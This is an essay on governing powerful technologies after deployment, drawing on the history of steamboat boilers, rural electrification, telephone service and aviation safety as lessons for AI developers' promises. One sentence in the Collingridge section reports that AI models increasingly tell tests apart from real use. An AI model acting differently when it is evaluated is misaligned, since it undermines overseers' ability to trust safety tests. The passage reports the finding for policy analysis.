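# Governing Powerful Technologies After Deployment: Historical Precedents for AI Developers' Promises of Broad Benefit

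## What it means to govern a technology after deployment

Governance after deployment means the rules, institutions and technical fixes that people add to a technology once it is in use. Much of what keeps everyday machinery safe was added this way. Steam boilers, cars and aircraft were all in use before anyone had written adequate safety rules. The inspectors, insurers, courts and better designs came later, often after many deaths.

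This history now matters for AI because several developers promise that their technology will benefit everyone, and some argue that people can work out its safety largely by using it. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compared AI with electricity and cars. How have societies and firms made powerful technologies safe and spread their benefits once they were already in use, and what does that imply for AI?

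### Deployment and dual use

Deploying a technology means putting it into use outside the place where its makers developed it. A boiler tested in a workshop, for example, is deployed when it begins driving a passenger steamboat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts from more than 30 countries, gives a similar definition for AI, in which a system is in deployment once real users can reach it.

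The line between development and deployment is not always clear. An AI company may give a model to its own engineers, then to a few business customers, and only later to the public, and each step lets more people find its faults or be harmed by them. Some risks also arise before deployment. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, Parson points to experiments that aimed to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals. The research itself carried the risk, even though no product existed.

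A dual-use technology has both peaceful and military uses or, more broadly, both helpful and harmful ones. Nuclear fission, the standard example, is used in both power stations and bombs. These uses also share equipment, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can, with further work, enrich it for a bomb. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applies the term to AI in both senses, and notes that software able to recognise faces and navigate could also guide an autonomous weapon. Dual use makes governance after deployment harder because a ban also stops the good uses, and because an inspector who finds the equipment still does not know how its owner intends to use it.

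### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology, which is seldom possible at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it but cannot tell what damage it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this out as a formal dilemma, using Collingridge's names for its halves, the "prediction horn" and the "control horn".

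Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a manufacturer or a legislature could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in social life. Seventy years later those effects were well known, but little about the car was still easy to change.

This hardening is called entrenchment. It is partly technical, because other technologies come to depend on the one in question and have to change with it. It is also political, because people who have a stake in a widely used product resist controls on it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that scholars cite Collingridge far more often than they engage with his arguments, and it recovers further obstacles from the original work. Competition narrows the range of options that anyone explores, and experts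 grow too loyal to the organisations that commission them. Large-scale technologies also involve long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, which make mistakes slow and expensive to undo.

Collingridge did not consider control hopeless, and advised preferring decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can reverse it at little cost. In practice this means favouring many small units over a few huge ones and keeping alternatives available. Croy objects that following this advice still requires prediction. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have said how much a more correctable car was worth. The objection is a good one, but an engineer can still see, without forecasting any particular harm, that a plant with a ten-year lead time is harder to reverse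 than a workshop machine. It remains difficult to know in advance whether the ability to reverse a decision will turn out to justify its cost.

The more common criticism is that Collingridge treats "early" and "late" as two separate stages. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that the book doesn't say very precisely what either word means. Croy asks whether the electric car of 1990 counted as new. Its makers couldn't foresee everything about it, but they could foresee far more than anyone could about the car in 1908, because eighty years of motoring had taught people most of what they needed to know. Knowledge and entrenchment both grow gradually, so there is a middle period when people know something about a technology and can still change some of it.

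Parson's treatment is more useful for reading history because it considers knowledge and control separately, without tying either to a technology's age. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, such as a new kind of factory that emits a known pollutant. These pose no great difficulty, and Parson puts most of the environmental successes of recent decades in this class. Airliners are too complex for anyone to calculate every path to disaster, but control is strong because a limited number of competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of backup, and nobody opposes preventing crashes. In some hard cases, scientists discover a new kind of harm after the product is already in wide use, as happened with smog from car exhausts in the 1950s. In others, the technology is a loose bundle of capabilities whose effects depend on how people choose to use it, and Parson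 includes AI among these.

Recent writers on AI have taken up Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects it to the "pacing problem", the tendency of legal institutions to move more slowly than the technology they regulate. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that companies keep deploying AI in critical services, where people may recognise a fault only after serious harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can act early and risk locking in ineffective rules, or wait for proof and leave people exposed. They also report that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a clean test result before deployment is weaker evidence than it used to be.

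### The tools

The stock of tools for governing a technology is fairly small, and the same ones turn up in one case after another.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. Bengio and colleagues count twelve AI companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. In industry self-regulation, firms go further by setting safety rules and enforcing them on one another, usually through a shared body that can shame or expel a member.

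Inspection means someone other than the operator examines the equipment or records. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Insurance spreads that cost among many customers and gives the insurer a reason to check how carefully they behave. Legislatures sometimes add a liability cap, a limit on what a company must pay for the harm an accident causes.

Licensing requires an operator to get permission from a public authority before starting, and the applicant has to show that the operation is safe enough. A treaty is a binding agreement between states. It normally binds companies only through the laws each state passes, and how well it works depends largely on whether the parties can verify what the others are doing.

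Courts tend to step in when none of the more deliberate tools exist. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a technology without formal rules is still subject to oversight because judges apply existing tort, criminal and contract law. The report cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet.

People disagree about how far the voluntary tools can be relied on. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on nuclear secrecy, gene splicing and the lie detector, concludes that self-policing by experts is never enough. Three cases are too few to prove that, but they do make it reasonable to ask what happens to a company that breaks a voluntary commitment. In early 2026, an AI company that did so often faced no legal consequences. Bengio and colleagues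 found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements.

### Safe, and shared

Developers often make two separate promises together, that a technology will be safe and that its benefits will reach people in general. In GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early plans for atomic energy, Zaidi and Dafoe describe a challenge with both parts: preventing destructive uses and an arms race while still allowing the benefits to spread.

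A technology can do well on access and badly on safety, or the reverse. Coal-fired power stations helped bring electricity to almost every American home, but Parson cites estimates that they caused 23,600 deaths a year from respiratory illness in 2004, falling to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined over decades, but this doesn't help people who cannot afford a ticket.

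There is a similar gap in AI use. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10 per cent. Making every model perfectly safe would not by itself change those figures.

The promises to limit a technology's harms and to spread its benefits widely require different policies. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and to go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to serve people who can pay, but much less incentive to address the harms or reach people who cannot pay. Licensing, inspection and liability address the harms, but they don't extend the benefits to more people. To do that, for example by bringing electricity to remote farms, governments have used subsidies,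 public ownership, price rules and agreements to share technology.

The aims sometimes conflict, as when a country that receives help with nuclear power also gains skills relevant to weapons. They can also support each other. Bengio and colleagues argue that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and so hinder adoption, which would mean that wide benefit depends partly on safety.

### What a precedent can show

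A historical case can serve as evidence in three ways, and each requires a different degree of resemblance to AI. First, it can show that something is possible. The safety of airliners shows that people can run a complex and dangerous system for decades with very few deaths, and this is true whether or not AI resembles an aircraft.

A case can also suggest a mechanism, but then it matters how closely the case resembles AI, because a mechanism works only where its conditions hold. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) tries to match different kinds of AI to different precedents, which implies that no single precedent fits all of AI. AI that poses serious risks, requires large resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor might suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology.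 AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain looks more like genetic engineering, and AI that poses minimal risks could be governed like the internet.

Finally, a historical case can serve as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many use the comparison to raise cautions, supply concepts or widen the range of options that people take seriously. None of these uses requires the technologies to be alike. A comparison is also useful if it shows why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

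Historical evidence has limits. Nobody can rerun history with one thing changed, many of the most dramatic episodes happened only once, and the surviving records are biased. Parson also cautions that when disasters are rare, a low death toll over a few decades may reflect either good management or luck. This matters to the dispute over whether people can learn to make AI safe by trial and error, because that method requires errors that are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive.

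Four questions make very different cases comparable.

Judging a promise requires knowing who made it and what they promised. A promise of safety needs different evidence from a promise of wide benefit, and a promise is worth more if someone can enforce it.

*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, a commentary on AI policy from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, separates failures to detect a risk from failures to act on a known one, where the response was late, diluted or absent. Only failures of detection fit the prediction half of Collingridge's dilemma. It can be hard to say when a danger became known, because the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. In the 1930s, experts had officially settled on a safe limit for lead exposure, but Genus and Stirling recall that the limit was wrong and came from the findings of one dominant scientist, Kehoe.

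An accident, a lawsuit, an insurer's losses, a war scare or a rival's better design might force action on a technology already in use. In Parson's account, advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two, then succeed as the activity grows too large to ignore and engineers show that cleaner or safer methods work. If only disasters had ever prompted action, the prospects would be poor for a technology whose first disaster might be very large.

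The harms of governing a technology late include deaths, lost money and the options closed off as the technology becomes entrenched. These have to be weighed against what people gain from having the technology sooner and from avoiding bad rules they might have written in ignorance. Only some of these losses can be made good. Parson counts late regulation as a success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

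## Steam boilers and electric power, 1816 to the 1950s

American steamboats carried passengers for decades before any federal law dealt with their boilers. Each explosion destroyed only one boat, so Americans could learn from the accident and put better boilers in later boats, though many people died in the process. Electric power raised a different problem, because it spread quickly through the cities but hardly reached the farms. In both cases private builders put the technology into service and government stepped in later, so we can assess how much each achieved.

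### Why boilers burst

A steamboat boiler was a long iron cylinder partly filled with water. A furnace heated the water, and flues carried hot gas through it. Steam collected at the top and pushed outward on the shell. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress on the metal equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness of the plate. At a pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in a boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates was therefore about 9,200 pounds per square inch. Sound wrought iron could withstand several times that, but corroded, badly made or overheated iron might not.

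Overheating was a particular danger on riverboats. Water covering the flues carried the heat away, but if the level dropped, the fire weakened the exposed metal until it gave way. The remaining water, far hotter than its normal boiling point, then flashed into steam and blew the boat apart. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why these explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fires going to avoid losing time raising steam again.

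One historian estimates that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio used high-pressure engines because the engines were cheap, simple and suited to a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled mechanics. Some of the engineers who ran them had apprenticed for only three months. Up to 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers, mostly in the east, had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones, although many people blamed high pressure itself.

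### Two federal laws

Congress took up boiler safety in response to disasters. In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a bill on high-pressure boilers soon failed in the House. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers exploded. Historians consider this the first federal research grant.

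The Institute's team experimented from 1831 to 1836 and blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers heard about these findings. The Institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. It reached a wide readership only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

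The first law followed the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838, which killed 151 people. It was the first federal safety regulation of any kind, but it was weak. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law did not specify what they should look for. Their only pay for this work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, calls the law's rules "loosely worded". The law also required courts to presume negligence whenever a boiler exploded, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

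The act that the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852 was far more exact. Passenger steamers had to meet its terms to get their papers. Each main port got a hull inspector and a boiler inspector, both subject to approval by the Secretary of the Treasury. Every year the boiler inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without exploding. The act limited a new boiler of the size described above to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to that one. It also required a water supply that kept working when the boat stood still, and let inspectors put a safety valve beyond the crew's reach. The government now paid for the inspections, and inspectors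 licensed pilots and engineers.

### What the 1852 law changed

The standard history is John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). According to Burke, an unregulated industry failed, deaths mounted, and scientists and an angry public gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest was enough protection. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, likewise credits the two laws with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths.

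Langlois and colleagues tested this account by measuring explosions on the western rivers relative to the distance passengers and crew travelled. Their yearly rates, averaged over successive periods, are as follows.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 4.8 | 34 |
| 1832–38 | 2.1 | 23 |
| 1839–45 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1846–52 | 0.8 | 10 |
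| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

Travel was becoming safer long before an effective law existed, which counts against Burke. But the death rate had stopped falling by the 1840s, and traffic was growing fast. The same data imply that deaths on these rivers rose from about 65 a year in 1839–45 to about 160 a year in 1846–52, so people who thought the problem was getting worse were right about the number of deaths.

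To separate the laws' effects from the trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted a regression to the 36 years of data, allowing for time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. The 1852 law was associated with roughly 65 per cent fewer explosions per mile and 83 per cent fewer deaths. The researchers also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On these figures, the law mainly made boats safer sooner. If the law caused the whole gap, it prevented around 80 explosions in eight years, at a time when each one killed about a dozen people.

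The inspections may not explain the whole gap. Just before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers even at the dock, and builders replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron. Glass water gauges became practical at about the same time. The draft study by Langlois and colleagues has one observation a year, so it cannot fully separate the effects of these improvements from those of the inspections, although the break in the data fits 1852 better than the other years they tried.

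They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their own results make that hard to accept, because the break they measured came with the inspections, while the research had reached few people for most of the period. Even if they are right, public funding would deserve the credit, not the boat owners. The builders deserve credit for the long improvement before 1852, which came from mechanics machining parts more precisely and making boilers easier to clean.

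Inspectors could also back the wrong device. The Evans safety guard was meant to warn the engineer of an unsafe boiler. The Treasury made it the main technical element of its safety programme in the mid-1850s, although it apparently did not work well (Bernhardt, 2008, master's thesis).

### Insurers and engineers

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories, and steamboat disasters continued. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from prison camps. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. Design World, an engineering trade publication, credits it with raising standards by combining insurance with inspection.

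*The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, a notice in Scientific American, reports that the company's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers in January 1871 and found 431 defects, 163 of which they considered dangerous. That is about one dangerous defect for every six boilers, and the inspectors had examined most of the boilers only from the outside.

Public authorities came to rely on this private system. Philadelphia's chief inspector accepted the company's certificates. In *Bradley v. Hartford* (1883), which arose from an explosion that killed a child, a federal court held that the company could be liable for a negligent inspection and a false certificate. The ruling gave an insurer's inspector a duty to people who had never bought a policy, though the child's parents still had to prove that the certificate overstated what the boiler could bear.

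Insurance reached only owners who chose to buy it. By Hartford's own count, one American boiler a day was still exploding in 1897. European governments had already taken different approaches to boiler safety. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* contrasts France, which set technical standards for boilers, with Britain, which relied on industrialists to regulate themselves.

The United States came to regulate boilers through a mixture of private standards and public law. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people, and the state wrote detailed boiler rules two years later. As other states began to write different rules, manufacturers faced having to build a different boiler for each market. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private society, appointed a committee in 1911, adopted a single boiler code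 in 1914 and published it in 1915. The code became binding when states and cities put it into law.

### Leveson's comparison with software

In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1994) drew a lesson from this history for computers that control dangerous equipment. She argued that there had been few accidents so far because engineers had been restrained about handing such equipment over to computers, and that this restraint was weakening as the economic benefits became clear.

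Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) restates the main parallel, which is between the engine and the boiler. Engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder and how strong their materials were, but they knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler, how corrosion weakened it, or why it exploded. They raised the pressure anyway. The safety devices they added did not work because they did not understand the processes they were guarding against. In Leveson's account, accident rates fell rapidly only when scientific understanding of boilers improved, well after the middle of the century.

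The claim about safeguards holds up well, as the Evans guard shows, but the claim's timing fits the western rivers less well. Explosions per mile fell by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and 1852, while most engineers still held mistaken theories. The Franklin Institute had settled several of the main questions by 1836. Crews already knew from experience that low water was dangerous, though they could not explain why, and such practical knowledge accounted for much of the decline before theory caught up.

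Operators have also been blamed for both steamboat and software accidents. Critics of the steamboats accused engineers of drunkenness and bad character, but the pump that stopped at every landing was a design fault. Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the official reports assigned blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why the operators had made their errors.

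Other parts of the boiler story depended on the physics of boilers. The pressure test worked because strength is continuous, so a shell that holds at 165 pounds will also hold at 110 unless it is later damaged. A program, by contrast, may handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical. *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems*, a NASA paper by Holloway that builds on Leveson's comparison, lists this discontinuous behaviour among the commonly cited differences between software and physical engineering. It also notes that software does not wear out, so a yearly inspection for corrosion has no direct equivalent.

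Backups also help less with software than with boilers. A second safety valve protects a boiler if the first one fails. But Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, and every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions. The Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were lost because of faults in how their components worked together, even though each component did what its designers had specified.

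Holloway thinks these differences are no excuse for ignoring older engineering, and that seems right. The lessons from boilers about pace and about distrusting safeguards that nobody can explain still apply. The inspector's pressure test, probably the most effective part of the 1852 law, does not carry over. Leveson adds that as single accidents become more destructive, we have to rely less on learning from them and more on preventing the first one.

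### Electricity in the city and on the farm

The main difficulty with electric power was the cost of reaching people. Nearly half of American non-farm homes had electricity in 1920, and about 85 per cent did by 1930, according to the Census Bureau's historical series. Over the same period, the share of farms with electricity rose from under 2 per cent to about 10 per cent. OpenAI has since cited this gap between farms and other homes as a precedent for access to AI. In the mid-1930s roughly nine farms in ten still had no power.

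Private utilities stopped at the edge of town because they didn't expect rural lines to be profitable. A mile of line in a city might serve dozens of customers, while a mile in the country served perhaps three or four and cost roughly $1,500 to $2,000 to build. The companies expected farmers to buy little electricity except for lighting, and often asked them to pay for the line themselves. That left farmers with less money for the motors and pumps that would have made the line profitable. Each company acted sensibly given its forecast, but expecting low sales gave it little reason to build the lines that would have tested that forecast.

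President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent a year later. Its officials had expected to lend mainly to utilities, but the utilities showed little interest, and most of the money went to cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. The REA lent them the cost of the lines at low interest, helped finance home wiring, and supplied standard designs that cut the cost of a line to less than $1,000 a mile. The cooperatives usually bought their electricity wholesale, often from the same companies that had declined to build. Some utilities responded by running their own lines into the most profitable parts of a cooperative's territory.

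Farms' access to electricity then rose quickly. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) report in *Flip the Switch* that the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years. Census figures show an even steeper rise, to about three in ten farms by 1940. The share reached nearly eight in ten by 1950 and more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s.

Kitchens and Fishback measured the effects of REA loans by comparing each county with itself through the 1930s, so that lasting differences between counties, such as soil or distance from a city, would not distort the results. They found that the loans contributed significantly to crop output and productivity, and helped to hold off declines in total farm output and land values during a bad decade for farming. Effects outside agriculture were much smaller. Borrowers repaid nearly all of the loans, so a subsidy that looked large when the government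 granted it cost taxpayers relatively little.

The REA favoured applicants who seemed likely to repay, so the loans may have gone to counties whose prospects were already improving, an important bias that this design cannot rule out. The policy also meant that a programme for people whom the market had passed over first served those among them who seemed more likely to repay.

*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) covers a longer period, 1930 to 1960, and uses the gradual spread of the whole power grid instead of the loans. Electricity raised farm employment, the farm population and rural property values in the short run, and counties that got it early grew faster for decades, even after every other county had it too. An early version of the study put the gain at roughly $50,000 per farm in 1990 dollars, compared with a cost of $7,200 to $16,000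 per mile of line. At those figures, even thinly settled districts were worth connecting. The utilities had been right that they would struggle to make money there, but their revenue did not include much of the benefit, which went to landowners.

Public ownership seems to have affected electricity prices less than public lending affected access to electricity. Kitchens and Jaworski, in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared more than 15,000 American markets and found that by 1940 public and private suppliers charged nearly the same for typical household use. They think the possibility that a town would buy out its supplier, or sell its own system, helped to restrain prices.

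Private companies, along with some city governments, had developed the generators and wired most towns before the REA existed, and without their power stations the cooperatives would have had little electricity to distribute. But after half a century in business, the companies had reached only about one farm in ten. Most of the remaining farms got power within twenty years of the first federal loans. Wartime and postwar prosperity helped, and private lines would no doubt have reached some of these farms eventually.

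### AT&T's promise of universal service

The telephone industry had made its own promise of wide access a generation earlier. From 1908 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), under its president Theodore Vail, advertised "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Milton Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) argues that Vail meant a single network in which every subscriber could call every other, rather than a telephone in every home, as the phrase now suggests. At the time thousands of independent companies competed with AT&T, and customers of one company often could not call customers of another, so universal service in Vail's sense was also an argument for monopoly.

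AT&T was buying its rivals and had taken control of the telegraph company Western Union. In 1913 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against it. That December an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General with an offer that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop acquiring competing telephone companies without official approval, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

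The commitment was formally voluntary, but the company made it during a lawsuit. The terms that the government could easily check, such as the sale of the shares, worked best. The limit on acquisitions lasted only until 1921, when Congress allowed telephone companies to merge with a federal regulator's approval.

The letter did not oblige AT&T to serve anyone who did not already have a telephone. In 1920 about 39 per cent of American farms had one, many on lines that farmers had strung themselves. By 1940, after two decades of farm depression, only 25 per cent did. In 1949 Congress extended the REA's lending to telephone lines, and ten years later about two-thirds of farms had a telephone.

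## Cars and aircraft: safety learned from accidents, 1903 to today

People who argue that a technology can be made safe after people start using it most often cite cars and aircraft. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has cited the turbojet, and OpenAI has cited the car. Both technologies became much safer while millions of people were using them, but in different ways. Aviation developed a system for learning from each crash, backed by the power to ground a whole fleet. Car engineers often knew of a remedy for years before most drivers benefited from it.

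### Control before power

The Wright brothers did much of their safety work before they had an aeroplane. After Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, lost control of a glider and died in 1896, the brothers decided that control was the main problem to solve. From 1900 they built gliders without engines and sometimes flew them from the ground like kites, so that a crash would hurt nobody. When they rode the gliders themselves, they stayed low over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They found the published aerodynamic tables unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. They added an engine only in 1903, once they could steer. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, worked on power first, and his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew.

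Jason Crawford's essay for The Roots of Progress, *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, offers the Wright brothers as a role model for managing risk. Crawford points out that they had to learn by trial and error because no theory was good enough to guide them. But most of their trials involved kites, models and gliders, which kept the number of dangerous flights small. Their example therefore supports careful work before deployment more than learning from public use. They also knew the danger they faced, unlike the early X-ray technicians who calibrated their machines with their bare hands, many of whom later had those hands amputated. Crawford does not claim that the Wrights' method would transfer directly to AI.

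Their caution did not prevent the first death. In September 1908 Orville Wright was demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army in Virginia when a propeller split and struck a wire bracing the tail. The machine dived into the ground, badly injuring Wright and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The brothers worked out the cause, changed the design and completed the Army's trials the next year.

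### From a crash to a rule

For more than twenty years after the first flight, an American could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Much of the industry wanted regulation, because crashes frightened away passengers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, write air traffic rules, investigate accidents, and publish their causes.

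This meant the department sometimes had to investigate its own failures. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but the government merged it into another agency two years later. Today's investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, became fully independent of the transport department in 1975.

After a serious crash today, the board's investigators collect the wreckage, flight recordings and maintenance records to reconstruct what happened. They look for causes and leave punishment to others. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The board then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations, so every airline and manufacturer can learn from a competitor's crash.

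The recommendations are not binding. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can make a fix compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, which forbids owners to fly the affected aircraft unless they carry out a specified inspection or repair. It can also change the rules for new designs or for training. The FAA may reject a recommendation or take years to act on it, even when the cause of an accident has been published.

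### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in scheduled service, from May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the air inside its cabin pushed outward at about 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual. Every flight put the cabin's metal skin under stress and then released it. Repeated stress can crack metal that would easily withstand the same stress once, a process called fatigue.

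De Havilland exceeded the safety rules of the day, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. The company designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure and tested sections of it at twice. It believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue, and the board that certified the aircraft agreed. Experts began to doubt this in mid-1952, and in 1953 de Havilland pressurised one of the test sections repeatedly. The section survived about 18,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the company expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights in its life.

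On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services at once. A committee of engineers listed possible causes, decided that fire was the most likely, and modified the aircraft to deal with everything on the list. They considered fatigue mainly in the wings, because the cabin had been tested through 18,000 pressure cycles, which seemed to rule out fatigue there. An official safety board acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions", and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

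The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre, took over the investigation. Its engineers put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. They used water, as the steamboat inspectors had when testing boilers, because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft in the tank had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, its cabin split at a window corner.

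Measurements then put the stress at the edge of the window at about 43,000 pounds per square inch, two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal near the corner.

De Havilland's fatigue test had misled the company because it reused a cabin section that had already been taken to twice normal pressure. That overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which reduced the stress there when the cabin returned to normal pressure, so the test section lasted much longer than an ordinary Comet would. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* identifies this reuse as the significant mistake. Even a sound test of one cabin would have left some doubt, because the fatigue lives of supposedly identical structures can differ by a factor of nine. The Comet lost off Elba had made 1,290 pressurised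 flights, and the one lost near Naples only 900.

Meanwhile the Royal Navy was raising the Elba wreck using underwater television cameras, and a recovered piece of the cabin roof showed metal fatigue beside a window. The court of inquiry accepted fatigue as the cause but did not blame de Havilland, which had followed what engineers then considered good practice. From July 1956 British rules required manufacturers to test a complete cabin under repeated loads, using one that had not already been through strength tests. A redesigned Comet returned to airline service in 1958. By then Boeing and other manufacturers were designing airliners so that other parts could carry the load if one failed, and with ways to stop a crack from spreading.

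The people who put the Comet back into service in March 1954 had worked hard and in good faith, but they had fixed the faults they could imagine without knowing what had caused the crash. The government found the cause only after it grounded every Comet and its engineers reproduced the failure. It could ground the whole fleet because there were few Comets and passengers could travel on other aircraft.

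### Learning without a crash

Fatal accidents often repeated mistakes that other crews had survived. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

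In April 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect and share warnings about hazards. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and alerts the industry. The FAA agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that people promptly report. AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, describes a "significant bureaucratic battle" within the government over this immunity. People have since sent in more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Because reporting is voluntary, the system is better at revealing a hazard than at measuring how common it is.

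Airlines now also analyse data from ordinary flights, looking for trends such as approaches flown too fast. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins traces much of this work to a group that industry, unions and government formed in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety. Higgins suggests that AI companies create a similar body and give users a button for reporting unsafe results. Pilots have a strong reason to report problems because they share the danger with their passengers, but an AI company's staff may lack that reason.

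Arnold Barnett of MIT has estimated the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide from 1968 onward, counting both accidents and deliberate attacks. The figures below are from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 1 per 750,000 |
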